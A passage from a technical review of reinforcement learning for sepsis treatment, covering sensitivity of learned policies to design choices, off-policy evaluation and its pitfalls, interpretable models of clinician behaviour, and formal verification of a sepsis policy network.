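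Having many good policies can also make it harder to check one of them. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) considers an auditor who can only present a policy with situations and observe its actions. It measures how many near-optimal policies differ in the states they visit and the actions they take there, and shows that under certain conditions such an audit can require exponentially many queries. The auditor could then miss a dangerous response to a rare kind of patient in a policy with an excellent average result. An auditor who can read the whole policy, or analyse its structure by computer, does not have to find that response by trial and error.

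## Repeated analyses: how arbitrary choices change the learned policy

The error bounds for an estimated model do not account for the choice of states, actions and rewards, which researchers make before estimating the model. Maes and colleagues argued that such choices are partly arbitrary. Two teams using the same hospital records and equally sensible settings could therefore arrive at very different treatment policies. Several groups have examined this for sepsis with sensitivity analysis, which means repeating an analysis with a setting changed and comparing the results.

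### Eight choices

A team first chooses its cohort, the patients whose records it will use. Two studies drew different cohorts from MIMIC-III, the database used to develop the AI Clinician. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, to ensure that everyone in the data needed treatment. About 40% of them died. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used 18,377 intensive-care stays, of which 5.9% ended in death. Narrowing the cohort focuses the analysis on patients for whom the dose matters, but leaves less data to learn from.

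The time step is hard to choose because vasopressors act almost at once. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. As Jeter and colleagues point out, the four-hour summary may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and an algorithm may learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Shorter steps reduce this problem but allow more flexible policies, which become unstable when data are limited.

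Teams also disagree about which features to include in the state. The AI Clinician used 48 variables, while Sun and Tang used 38. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed a variable for the fluid given in the current four hours because that fluid is part of the action the policy has to choose.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) divided doses into bands using the quartiles of what doctors had given, while Sun and Tang used fixed clinical limits. Quartiles put similar amounts of data in each band, but the same band can cover different doses in another hospital. With fixed limits, each band covers the same doses everywhere, but some bands may be almost empty.

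Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup note in *Reward the Reward Designer* that healthcare, unlike games, has no natural reward signal, so somebody has to design one. Options for the reward range from survival at 90 days to changes in a severity score every few hours.

A high discount factor gives more weight to the patient's long-term outcomes, but Jiang and colleagues found that a lower one can produce better policies when data are scarce. The effect of the discount factor also depends on the length of the time step. With γ = 0.99, a reward 72 hours away counts for 83% of its full value in four-hour steps but only 48% in one-hour steps. Discounting can also give a policy a better score for delaying death. If death scores −100, a death after 18 steps counts as −83 and a death after two steps as −98. This difference disappears if death scores 0 and only survival earns points, as in Sun and Tang's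 reward.

Teams that use neural networks must also choose an architecture and a random seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights. Nobody has a medical reason to prefer one seed to another. Even two options for each of the eight choices give 256 possible analyses.

### Five changes to one network

Lu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They described up to 72 hours of each stay for 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, in one-hour steps. A recurrent network (an LSTM) compressed each patient's history, including past doses, into the state. They learned the policy with a dueling double deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each action, here each of 25 dose combinations. "Double" means that one network picks the best next action and another estimates its value, which reduces the optimiser's curse. "Dueling" means that the network estimates the value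 of the patient's condition separately from the extra value of each treatment.

The reward was the fall in the log-odds of death within 30 days, as estimated by a separate prediction model. This formula contains a judgement about which reductions in risk matter more. A fall in risk from 20% to 10% gives a reward of 0.81, while a fall from 60% to 50% gives only 0.41, although both save ten lives per hundred patients.

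Lu and colleagues then changed five settings. Since nobody knows the correct policy, they compared how often each version recommended each dose combination across all time points in the test records.

Removing past doses from the state made the policy recommend a vasopressor at every time point, and the recommended amounts increased by 1.6 to 1.8 times for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times for fluid. Lu and colleagues have a plausible explanation. More fluid is more likely to harm a patient who has already had a lot, so doctors hold back. If the state leaves out past doses, this patient looks the same as one who has had very little. The patients who do get more fluid are mostly those who can still tolerate it, so fluid looks safer than it is. All three earlier sepsis studies with deep Q-networks had left out past doses.

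With four-hour steps, the policy recommended vasopressors 40% more often and fluid alone 34% less often. The researchers also replaced the hourly reward with several mixtures of survival time and organ function at the end of the stay. With every mixture, the policy recommended high fluid doses more often, and with one it recommended the maximum dose 40% of the time. This comparison is slightly less controlled than the others because the researchers also had to change how they picked the best of five training runs, as their usual method did not work with the long-term rewards.

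The fourth change replaced the LSTM with a GRU, a similar design that performs about as well on many tasks. The GRU version recommended fluid more often than either the doctors or the LSTM version. Four-hour time steps led to more high vasopressor doses with the LSTM but more high fluid doses with the GRU, so testing one setting at a time can miss how the settings interact. Lu and colleagues found no clinical or statistical reason to prefer either network.

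Finally, they changed only the random seed. Fluid recommendations stayed fairly stable, but vasopressor recommendations varied considerably. The policies had similar estimated values, so the algorithm had no basis for choosing between them. The policies may be about equally good, or the estimates may be too crude to show which ones are harmful.

These comparisons probably understate the disagreement, because they add up doses over all patients. Two policies could each recommend vasopressors 30% of the time and never agree on who should get them.

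A recommendation can be wrong even if it stays nearly the same when the settings change. For patients with mild organ failure, both networks were five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors. They also rarely recommended the maximum doses that doctors commonly gave to the sickest patients. Lu and colleagues call these recommendations clearly harmful and suspect that the models did not account properly for severity.

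### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Policies with different time steps are hard to compare because each one needs differently prepared data. Sun and Tang dealt with this by using the same patients and procedure for steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. They scaled the fluid bands to the step length, so the highest band began at 500 mL for one-hour steps and 2,000 mL for four-hour steps.

They then converted actions between the time steps. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated its action for four steps. To test a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they assumed that its first dose continued for all four hours, added up the range of fluid this could deliver, and chose the four-hour dose band that overlapped most with that range. For vasopressors, they took the highest level. Holding the first dose for four hours makes the comparison possible, but it removes the main advantage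 of a one-hour policy, which is that it can respond to changes within those four hours.

Their learning algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning, considers only doses that doctors were reasonably likely to give in a similar situation, so it needs an estimate of the doctors' behaviour. In one set-up, Sun and Tang used a fixed estimate from the most similar recorded cases. In the other, they trained a neural network to make the estimate at the same time as they trained the policy. The table gives the estimated values on test data. A value of 100 would mean that every patient survived, and the doctors scored 94.1.

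| Estimate of doctors' behaviour | Test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 hour | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6* | 93.3 |
| Fixed | 2 hours | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4* | 91.8 |
| Fixed | 4 hours | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Fixed | 8 hours | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 |
| Neural network | 1 hour | 95.7 | 93.8 | 90.6* | 96.4* |
| Neural network | 2 hours | 93.5* | 93.7 | 91.1* | 96.9* |
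| Neural network | 4 hours | 96.4* | 95.4 | 94.0 | 96.5* |
| Neural network | 8 hours | 93.6* | 91.7* | 97.1 | 94.1 |

An asterisk means that the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information) was below the minimum Sun and Tang set. They selected a separate policy for each cell, so the test results in a column may be for different policies.

On one-hour data, the four-hour policy had the highest score in the fixed set-up and the lowest in the neural-network set-up. Both scores depend on small effective sample sizes. Effective sample sizes were low in nine of the sixteen tests in the neural-network set-up but in only two in the fixed set-up, probably because Sun and Tang always used the fixed estimate for testing. The neural-network policies were therefore trained with one estimate of what doctors do and tested with another, which leaves fewer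 records that resemble their recommendations.

Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours with a fixed estimate were the best and most stable overall. The advantage is small, though. For the one-hour policy on one-hour data, the 95% confidence interval is 93.5 to 97.9, which includes the doctors' score. The researchers also set the minimum sample sizes by hand. The results are a good reason to stop treating four-hour steps as the default, but they don't establish a better default.

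Researchers can also study timing with simulated patients. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator, built from clinical records, in which a policy can choose both the dose and how long to continue it. The paper reports that timing materially affected performance. Researchers can try policies directly in a simulator, but building one requires further choices, including which equations to use to describe the patient's body.

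### When doing nothing beats the doctors

Jeter and colleagues started from the finding that, in most of the original AI Clinician study's 500 models, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. Since untreated septic shock is extremely dangerous, this suggests a fault in the model or the evaluation. They asked for the code, did not get it for several months, and rebuilt the system with one-hour time steps.

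Their version also seemed to outperform the doctors, with an estimated mortality of about 30% instead of 40%. But for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the target for many hours, it recommended no treatment. Jeter and colleagues partly blame the reward, which counted only long-term survival and didn't directly reward correcting low blood pressure. They add that the AI Clinician's developers had themselves written a commentary criticising the omission of intermediate rewards. The reanalysis cannot isolate the cause of the error because it changed the cohort and the time step together, and one patient's chart doesn't show how common the error was.

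Luo and colleagues found that many earlier studies had omitted simple baselines. They tested ten policies, including random doses, no drugs and maximum drugs, with three rewards and nine evaluation metrics. They also included a network that predicted what doctors would do. In 17,550 evaluations, the results varied considerably with the reward and the metric, and random policies sometimes outperformed reinforcement learning. The evaluation metric is therefore a ninth choice, and a team that tries several can find one that makes its policy look good.

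### What the reward counts

A reward formula can obscure how heavily each measurement counts. One of the rewards that Luo and colleagues compared uses the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate, a substance in the blood that can indicate a lack of oxygen in the tissues. A one-point increase in SOFA lowers the reward by 0.125, while a 1 mmol/L increase in lactate lowers it by 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. That increase in lactate therefore lowers the reward about as much as a twelve-point increase in SOFA, which is half of the whole scale.

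The other reward uses NEWS2, a warning score for abnormal vital signs. It subtracts the patient's score, scaled from 0 to 1, at every step and another 1 if the patient dies. Suppose one patient dies after two steps with a score of 0.8 at each, and another survives 18 steps with an average score of 0.3. Without discounting, the first total is −2.6 and the second is −5.4, so the patient who dies gets the higher total. This unintended effect is easy to miss because the formula looks medically sensible.

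Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, compared rewards on 7,501 sepsis patients. They scored all the policies with one further reward, written by a language model. The policy trained on survival alone scored −45.3, the one trained on changes in SOFA −13.1, and the one trained on the researchers' own new reward −12.4. The doctors scored −54.5. These scores measure how well each policy served the language model's reward, not how many patients would survive. A scoring rule that counted only survival could rank the policies differently.

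Xu and colleagues also counted survival to discharge from intensive care rather than survival at 90 days. They argue that a policy should not be penalised for a death long after discharge that it could not have prevented. The counterargument is that some treatments cause harm slowly, and a reward that stops at discharge would not count that harm.

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained the same algorithm with four rewards on 25,370 intensive-care stays. Three were of existing types, based on survival, on SOFA with lactate, and on NEWS2. For the fourth, a language model rated each patient's course from 1 to 5 using the discharge summary, and the researchers trained a reward to reproduce the order of the ratings. They did not compare the four rewards on a common score because they considered such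 comparisons ill-posed.

They then examined whether patients did worse when their doctors' doses were further from a policy's recommendations. The association with deaths in hospital was about equally strong for the survival, SOFA and discharge-summary policies. Distance from the discharge-summary policy had the strongest association with heavy drug use and slow recovery. Tan and colleagues see this as a sign that the policy achieves similar survival with less treatment. But a policy that recommends low doses is necessarily far from high doses, which doctors probably gave to sicker patients. They adjusted for initial severity, but not for patients who got worse later, and they describe their results as associations.

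Their five-point scale also contains value judgements. It rates a rapid and possibly avoidable death one point below a slow death despite treatment, and a partial recovery one point below a good one. The training method treats these gaps as equally large. Three clinicians agreed with the language model's ratings about as well as they agreed with one another, but this only shows that the clinicians and the model applied the scale consistently.

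More data cannot settle such judgements. Suppose 80% of patients survive with treatment A and 20% need dialysis, while 78% survive with treatment B and 5% need dialysis. If avoiding one case of dialysis is worth w lives saved, the scores are

A: 0.80 − 0.20w

B: 0.78 − 0.05w

B is better if 0.15w exceeds 0.02, that is, if w exceeds 0.133. Among 100 patients, B causes two more deaths than A but spares 15 people dialysis, so B is better only if sparing 7.5 people dialysis is worth more than saving one life. If the reward counts only survival, w is zero and A is always better.

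The threshold is also statistically uncertain. With 1,000 patients per treatment, the difference in survival has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Changing the difference by one standard error in either direction moves the threshold to about 0.01 or 0.25. A larger study would narrow this range, but a hospital would still have to choose w.

### What an interpretable policy adds

Evidence from deep networks trained on sepsis records supports the claim that arbitrary choices change the learned policy, but these choices are arbitrary in different ways. Medical knowledge makes it clear that past doses belong in the state. Medicine and statistics give no basis for preferring one random seed, but a team can train many networks and see where they agree. To set the reward, someone has to decide how much survival, organ damage and the burden of treatment matter.

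Researchers still have to make most of these choices when the policy is interpretable. A small decision tree trained on the wrong cohort or reward will be wrong for the same reasons as a neural network. Searching through all small trees eliminates the choice of random seed and network architecture, but researchers then have to choose the tree's depth and the tests allowed at its nodes.

With an interpretable policy, people can see how a choice changed the rule. The policy of never giving drugs is fully interpretable, which is why its high score immediately looked suspicious. If a tree trained without past doses recommended vasopressors for everyone, a doctor would reject it just as quickly. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. Suppose two trees, trained with w = 0.1 and w = 0.2 in the reward, switch from treatment A to treatment B at different levels of kidney function. A doctor can see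 exactly where they differ, but neither tree contains any evidence about which w is right.

Sensitivity analysis can also reveal faults in a policy when no one understands the network behind it. Lu and colleagues found the constant vasopressor use and the overtreatment of mild cases by counting recommendations. They suggest training policies with many different settings and having medical experts examine only the recommendations on which the policies agree. This could filter out recommendations that depend on the random seed or the choice of network, but not errors that all the policies learned from the same records.

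Counting also depends on knowing which patients to count separately. Jeter and colleagues describe a hypothetical policy that follows normal practice for most patients but withdraws treatment from those with many other illnesses. If such patients are rare, the overall distribution of doses would look almost normal, and an analyst who grouped patients only by sepsis severity could miss the problem. If the same policy were written as a small decision tree, the analyst could see a branch that gives no treatment to patients with many other illnesses.

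## Patient records: what they can show about a policy nobody has followed

The AI Clinician's estimated value of 84.5 came from the records of patients whose doctors never saw its recommendations. Off-policy evaluation produces such estimates by finding patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have, and using them to represent the rest.

### Weighting the patients

The most common method is importance sampling. Analysts first estimate the behaviour policy b, where b(a | s) is the probability that a doctor gives dose a to a patient in state s. With 750 clusters as states, they can count how often doctors gave each dose in each cluster. They then compare how likely each patient's whole course of treatment was under the new policy π and under the doctors. The ratio is the patient's weight:

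w_i = product over all steps t of π(a_t | s_t) / b(a_t | s_t)

Suppose doctors choose the dose the new policy recommends with probability 0.5 at the first decision and 0.25 at the second. A patient who received the recommended dose both times has a weight of (1/0.5) × (1/0.25) = 8. The patient represents eight similar people, seven of whom received something else at one or both decisions. If the new policy is deterministic, meaning it allows only one dose per state, a patient who received something else even once has a weight of zero.

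In ordinary importance sampling, analysts multiply each patient's outcome R_i by the weight, add up the results and divide by the number of patients. If the weights are correct, this gives the right answer on average. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead:

V̂ = Σ w_i R_i / Σ w_i

The difference between ordinary and weighted importance sampling matters when few patients' treatment matches the policy. If a deterministic policy agrees with the doctors on half of all steps, and agreement at one step is independent of agreement at the others, it matches a patient's whole 12-step course with probability (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. About four of the 17,083 admissions behind the AI Clinician would then match, each with a weight of 4,096. If five match and all survive, ordinary importance sampling estimates a survival rate of 120%. Weighted importance sampling estimates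 100%, which is possible but still rests on five patients. It is also biased in small samples. With a single patient, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's outcome under the doctors' treatment.

The effective sample size shows how much information is left after weighting:

n_e = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If all the weights are equal, n_e is the number of patients. If there are ten patients, and one has a weight of 91 and the others have a weight of 1, n_e is only 1.2.

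The weights also depend on how accurately analysts estimate b. If they overestimate the doctors' probabilities by 10% at each of 12 steps, the weight is too small by a factor of about three.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues examined how reliable such estimates are in sepsis in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). The team, which included Komorowski and Celi, who had worked on the AI Clinician, used data from 19,275 patients in MIMIC-III and kept the AI Clinician's time step, number of dose combinations and number of clusters. They split the data at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and testing it on the remaining 3,855.

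On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. n_e can't exceed that number, and it is lower if the weights are unequal. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched only 167 patients. Doctors vary enough that hardly any fixed rule matches a long course of treatment, so the small number of matches can't be explained only by the learned policy being unusual.

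The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. If a policy has a 50% chance of agreeing with the doctors at each step, it will match about one in eight three-step courses of treatment, but only one in 8,192 thirteen-step courses. Long courses that do match get much larger weights, which would correct the imbalance in an enormous database, but a database of 3,855 patients may not contain any.

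Sepsis is particularly difficult because the outcome comes only at the end. Gottesman and colleagues point out that in diabetes care, blood sugar can provide a reward at every step, so a course of treatment that matches the policy for a few steps still provides evidence about those steps. In sepsis, analysts need courses of treatment that match the policy from start to finish.

The estimates varied widely. Ordinary importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Predicting the policy's value from the estimated MDP gave about 70, compared with 30 for the doctors. With the discount factor the researchers used, a value of about 50 would mean that nobody died, and a value of 70 would also require patients to leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

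Weighted importance sampling gave more believable estimates, but the policy that scored best was to treat nobody. Jeter and colleagues later found the same result in the AI Clinician's data. Only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors at any step match this policy, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are less ill. The weights should correct for this by comparing patients in the same state, but they can't if patients grouped into the same state differ in how ill they are.

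Doubly robust estimators start from a model's prediction and apply weights only to its errors. If the model predicts 0.8 for a patient who survives (counted as 1), the weight multiplies 0.2 instead of 1, so the estimate varies less. The learned policy seemed to beat the doctors under a weighted version of this method, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers used weighting alone. The doubly robust estimate retains some of the model's upward bias.

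Komorowski and colleagues had also reported that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones, so a graph of mortality against the difference between the two doses is U-shaped. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph with random doses or no treatment as the recommendation, and got the same U shape. For vasopressors, the curves for all three policies were indistinguishable.

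They trace this to the problem that also weakens Tan and colleagues' results. Doctors give sicker patients higher doses, so any policy that recommends low doses will seem to agree with the doctors of the patients who survived. The learned policy's doses were low on the graph's scale because its dose bands followed the quartiles of the doses doctors gave. A few patients received very large amounts, so the typical doses in all but the top band were close to zero by comparison.

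Gottesman and colleagues recommend that researchers always examine the weights and evaluate only policies similar to what doctors already do. They think records can show which of the treatments in use worked best, but cannot identify an excellent treatment that nobody has tried.

### Newer estimators and the same few patients

Much of the later work tries to make the estimates less variable. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, proposed an estimator that compares the estimated value of the current decision with an average over the decisions so far. They applied their methods to the records of 14,012 patients and concluded that the learned policy could reduce mortality "by a large margin". The policy treated none of those patients, so this conclusion depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

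An average can also hide a risk of very bad outcomes. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, use a neural network to estimate the whole distribution of a policy's returns. The network takes a state, an action and a number between 0 and 1, and outputs the corresponding quantile, so 0.1 gives the return that one case in ten falls below. The researchers train it repeatedly, each time on the observed reward plus a random draw from the previous version's prediction for the next state. They prove that, under their assumptions, estimating the whole distribution this way takes no more data than standard methods need to estimate the average.

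The distribution would be useful if the reward counted organ damage or the burden of treatment. When the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the average already determines the distribution, so estimating the distribution adds little. The proof also assumes that the doctors' choices depend only on the recorded state and chance, which is often doubtful in intensive care.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) shows how misleading the estimates can still be. It compares several sepsis policies using weighted importance sampling on the records of 2,297 test patients, with a reward for survival.

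| Policy | Estimated value | Middle half of the estimates | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' practice | 71.6 | 70.7 to 72.2 | 2,297 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 73.7 to 76.6 | 629 |
| Single most common treatment | 74.1 | 66.8 to 82.9 | 64 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 76.3 to 88.2 | 19 |
| Q-learning on clusters | 86.0 | 80.3 to 92.3 | 14 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 70.9 to 98.9 | 1.7 |
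| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7 to 99.6 | 1.6 |

Anyone who judged policies only by their estimated values would choose treatments at random. Most patients in the data survived, so an estimate based on only one or two patients is usually close to the maximum and occasionally very low.

One remedy is to evaluate policies that allow more than one treatment. In data on rheumatoid arthritis, Matsson found that deterministic policies had an average effective sample size of 3 out of 779 patients, and that giving every treatment at least a 1% chance of selection raised this only to 5. Policies based on common treatments do much better. Matsson fits a decision tree to the doctors' behaviour, keeps the k most common treatments at each endpoint, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 3, the effective sample size is 629, and the policy is interpretable if the tree is small.

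This policy also scored slightly higher than the doctors, perhaps because the rarer treatments are worse. But the patients who receive them may also be unusual in ways that nobody recorded, which would make a policy that leaves those treatments out look better than it is.

### Hidden confounding

Importance sampling needs two assumptions. The first is overlap, which means that doctors sometimes give each treatment the new policy might choose. Analysts can at least partly check this. The second is sequential ignorability, which means that among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice is unrelated to how each patient would respond to the alternatives. No statistical test can confirm this, because the records never show how a patient would have done on a treatment they didn't receive.

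The second assumption can fail in many ways in intensive care. Doctors sedate patients before inserting a breathing tube, and the sedation often lowers blood pressure. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes patients to whom this had probably happened. An algorithm that receives only blood pressure and laboratory values has no information about the sedation, which the doctor at the bedside knows about.

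Suppose 1,000 patients have identical recorded readings. Half have low blood pressure because of sedation, and 95% of them would survive with or without a vasopressor. The other half are in worsening shock, and 70% of them would survive with the drug but only 60% without it. The doctors can tell the groups apart, so they give the drug to 100 of the sedated patients and 400 of those in worsening shock. In the records, 75% of the treated patients survive, compared with 88% of the untreated patients.

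Now an analyst evaluates a policy of withholding the drug. Half of the patients went untreated, so each of them gets a weight of 2, and the estimated survival rate is 88%. In reality, 77.5% would survive if nobody received the drug, and 82.5% if everybody did. The analyst would therefore recommend withholding a drug that saves lives. A thousand times as many records would greatly reduce the margin of error but leave the estimate at 88%. The effective sample size is 500 out of 1,000, which is too large to alert the analyst to the problem.

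Zhang and colleagues looked for the missing reasons in the progress notes of 50 patients whose doctors had acted differently from a learned policy. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for specific actions.

Researchers can also hide a confounder by discarding information in the records, such as past doses. Clustering patients can discard information less obviously. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters and repeated the procedure from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Doctors can help by looking at a list of variables or a cluster and saying what is missing.

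### Models of what doctors do

The behaviour policy b is a natural place for such a check, because every weight depends on it and doctors know how they practise. If b is a neural network, doctors can't compare it with their own reasoning. An interpretable model allows that comparison, provided it predicts treatment about as well.

In Matsson's sepsis data, a decision tree was nearly as good as a recurrent neural network at telling apart the treatments doctors chose. The tree scored 86.9 and the network 88.1, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But an overall score can be misleading. A model that used only the previous dose also scored surprisingly well, because doctors often continue the current treatment. Matsson found its weaknesses by examining groups of patients and stages of treatment separately. A doctor who read such a model would see immediately that it doesn't use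 the patient's condition.

In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) developed decision trees that take a patient's history into account. At each visit or time step, the tree predicts the doctor's action from the new measurements and a summary of the past, and updates the summary. They tested it on antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive-care patients, using eight measurements such as temperature and white blood cell count. On the same kind of scale, the tree scored 68, a recurrent network 67 and an ordinary tree without history 50. Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand each model's decision process, giving the ordinary tree 9.3 out of 10, the tree with history 8.3 and the network 0.3.

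These scores measure how well a model ranks cases, but importance sampling depends on accurate probabilities. The Brier score measures that accuracy, and on the antibiotic data the network scored 0.16 and the new tree 0.19 (lower is better). So weights calculated with the tree might be less accurate than weights calculated with the network, and the ranking scores wouldn't show this.

A score of 68 also means that the measurements leave much of the doctors' behaviour unexplained. Doctors may differ in their habits, which is useful because similar patients then receive different treatments. Or they may have relied on information outside the eight measurements, such as bacterial cultures, which would be hidden confounding. The model fits equally well in both cases, but a doctor who reads it might notice that the cultures are missing.

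Models of this kind also identify surprising decisions. In a separate dataset on Alzheimer's disease, Pace and colleagues found that in 8.4% of visits doctors had not ordered a brain scan although the tree predicted one with 90% certainty. If a new policy also called for no scan at such a visit, the patient's weight would increase at least tenfold. Those visits are worth checking, because they could be mistakes, data errors or good decisions made for unrecorded reasons.

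Another approach is to describe behaviour through typical patients. Matsson trained a neural network that predicts treatment by comparing each patient with a few real cases, called prototypes. Ten prototypes were enough to model sepsis treatment accurately. At the start of treatment, every patient was closest to one of two prototypes. One was relatively healthy, and for patients closest to it, Matsson could compare the AI Clinician with the doctors in some detail. For patients closest to the other, the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors much more aggressively than doctors did, and its estimated value was less certain. A specialist can use that case to judge whether the strategy makes medical sense, instead of judging a single average for thousands of patients.

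In a simulator where the true behaviour policy was known, prototypes distorted the weights more than an ordinary neural network did, and the distortion grew with the length of treatment.

When an estimate depends on very few patients, experts can also read the records behind it. In 2020, Gottesman and others proposed showing experts the recorded transitions that influence an estimate most. If a policy looks good mainly because of one implausible blood pressure reading, a doctor may quickly recognise the error.

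### Nineteen decisions about low blood pressure

Zhang and colleagues designed a policy to be inspected. They used 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III in which the mean arterial pressure had fallen below 65 mmHg at least three times. They divided the stays into one-hour steps, each described by 123 variables. The policy chooses between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, and fluids with vasopressors, but it doesn't set doses.

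The researchers first trained a model to predict the doctors' choices, then used the importance of each variable in that model to measure how similar two patients were. A moment counted as a decision point if doctors had given each of at least two treatments to 20 or more very similar patients. They grouped these points into regions, and split a region further if the patients who received different treatments had clearly different readings. This reduces confounding by recorded variables, but not by unrecorded ones.

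The procedure reduced 102,844 time points to 19 decision regions. In those regions, the researchers computed the best treatment under three rewards, one based on blood pressure, one on the estimated risk of death and one on survival. Everywhere else, the policies copy the doctors. On a common scale that combined blood pressure and mortality, current practice scored −0.67, and the three learned policies scored between −0.48 and −0.30.

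The effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts with the same data had reached a few hundred at most. Copying the doctors almost everywhere helps, because only decisions inside the regions can change a patient's weight. The researchers also capped the largest weights, which increases the effective sample size but introduces some bias. Treating each stay in a region as one decision may also introduce bias. A patient who received fluids and later vasopressors counted as having received both, and patients who stay in a region longer have more time to receive both.

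Zhang and colleagues regard the estimates as a reason to inspect the policies closely, which is feasible with 19 regions, and not as proof that the policies are correct. Citing 2019 guidelines by Gottesman and others, they warn that all off-policy evaluation methods have major statistical limitations and that a promising estimate doesn't guarantee a safe treatment. Feedback from clinicians had already led them to add variables and to concentrate on patients below 65 mmHg.

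Some recommendations looked questionable. In two regions, the policies tended to favour both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses. In one of these regions, patients also needed a lot of oxygen, and doctors may have limited fluids for fear that they would enter the lungs.

In the two regions with the lowest blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that treatment may make little difference to patients this ill. Gottesman and colleagues had earlier found that their sepsis policies recommended minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure. They attributed this to the data, in which nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so an algorithm may rate whatever doctors rarely try as better. Any doctor would question this recommendation, whichever explanation is right.

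Two of the policies recommended no treatment for patients with borderline blood pressure whose lactate, urine output and most other readings gave little cause for concern. Doctors tended to give these patients vasopressors. The policies' recommendation is harder to judge here, but Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable, and it fits a wider trend towards less treatment in intensive care.

The rule may well be an improvement. But the records could look the same if doctors had withheld vasopressors from patients they could see were about to recover, for instance because a sedative was wearing off. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right by reading the rule, because it is equally sensible under both. Its plausibility even makes a fault in the data harder to catch, since a doctor who agrees with a recommendation has little reason to look for one. To settle the question, researchers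 need evidence from outside the records, such as a prospective trial that randomly assigns patients to receive the drug or not.

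## Formal verification: what can be proved about a policy before use

Estimates of a policy's value from patient records are uncertain. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical model of the patients to prove what must happen in that model under the policy. Maes and colleagues expected desirable properties to be much harder to establish for a black-box policy than for an interpretable one.

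A proof requires a model of the system, a precisely stated property and a policy in a form the verification tool can process. Some properties concern a single decision, such as never ordering the highest vasopressor dose for a patient with normal blood pressure. Checking these requires only knowing which dose the policy gives in each state. Other properties concern the whole course of treatment, such as a survival rate of at least 85%. Checking these also requires modeling how patients respond to each dose.

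### An exact check of a sepsis network

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) verified a neural network for the ICU-Sepsis MDP. Choudhary and others built this benchmark from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patient records, following the AI Clinician's data processing. It has 717 states and 25 dose combinations, and the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. One state is an artificial starting point from which patients enter the clinical states in the proportions found at admission.

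The method is model checking, in which a program computes the exact probability of an event in a model. In Gross's example, treatment A in state 0 leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to state 1 with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From state 1, the only treatment leads to survival with probability 0.8. The chance of survival from state 0 is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 with A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 with B. No policy can do better than 0.86 or worse than 0.32.

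In the full model, patients can return to earlier states, so the program has to solve the equations for all states together. If x(s) is the probability of survival from state s under policy π, then

x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) x(s′)

with x = 1 for survival and x = 0 for death. To find the best any policy can do, the program takes the highest sum over all 25 doses in each state.

In the ICU-Sepsis model, the best possible survival rate is 0.8751 and the worst is 0.633. The program also showed that, under any policy, at least 44% of patients reach a state in the top quarter for organ failure, and at least 5% die without reaching one. There are far too many policies to try one by one, but these results hold for all of them.

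Gross then trained a network with four layers of 512 neurons and roughly 800,000 adjustable parameters. The network first learned to copy the optimal policy the model checker had found. It then trained further by reinforcement learning, while a safeguard replaced every suboptimal dose with an optimal one.

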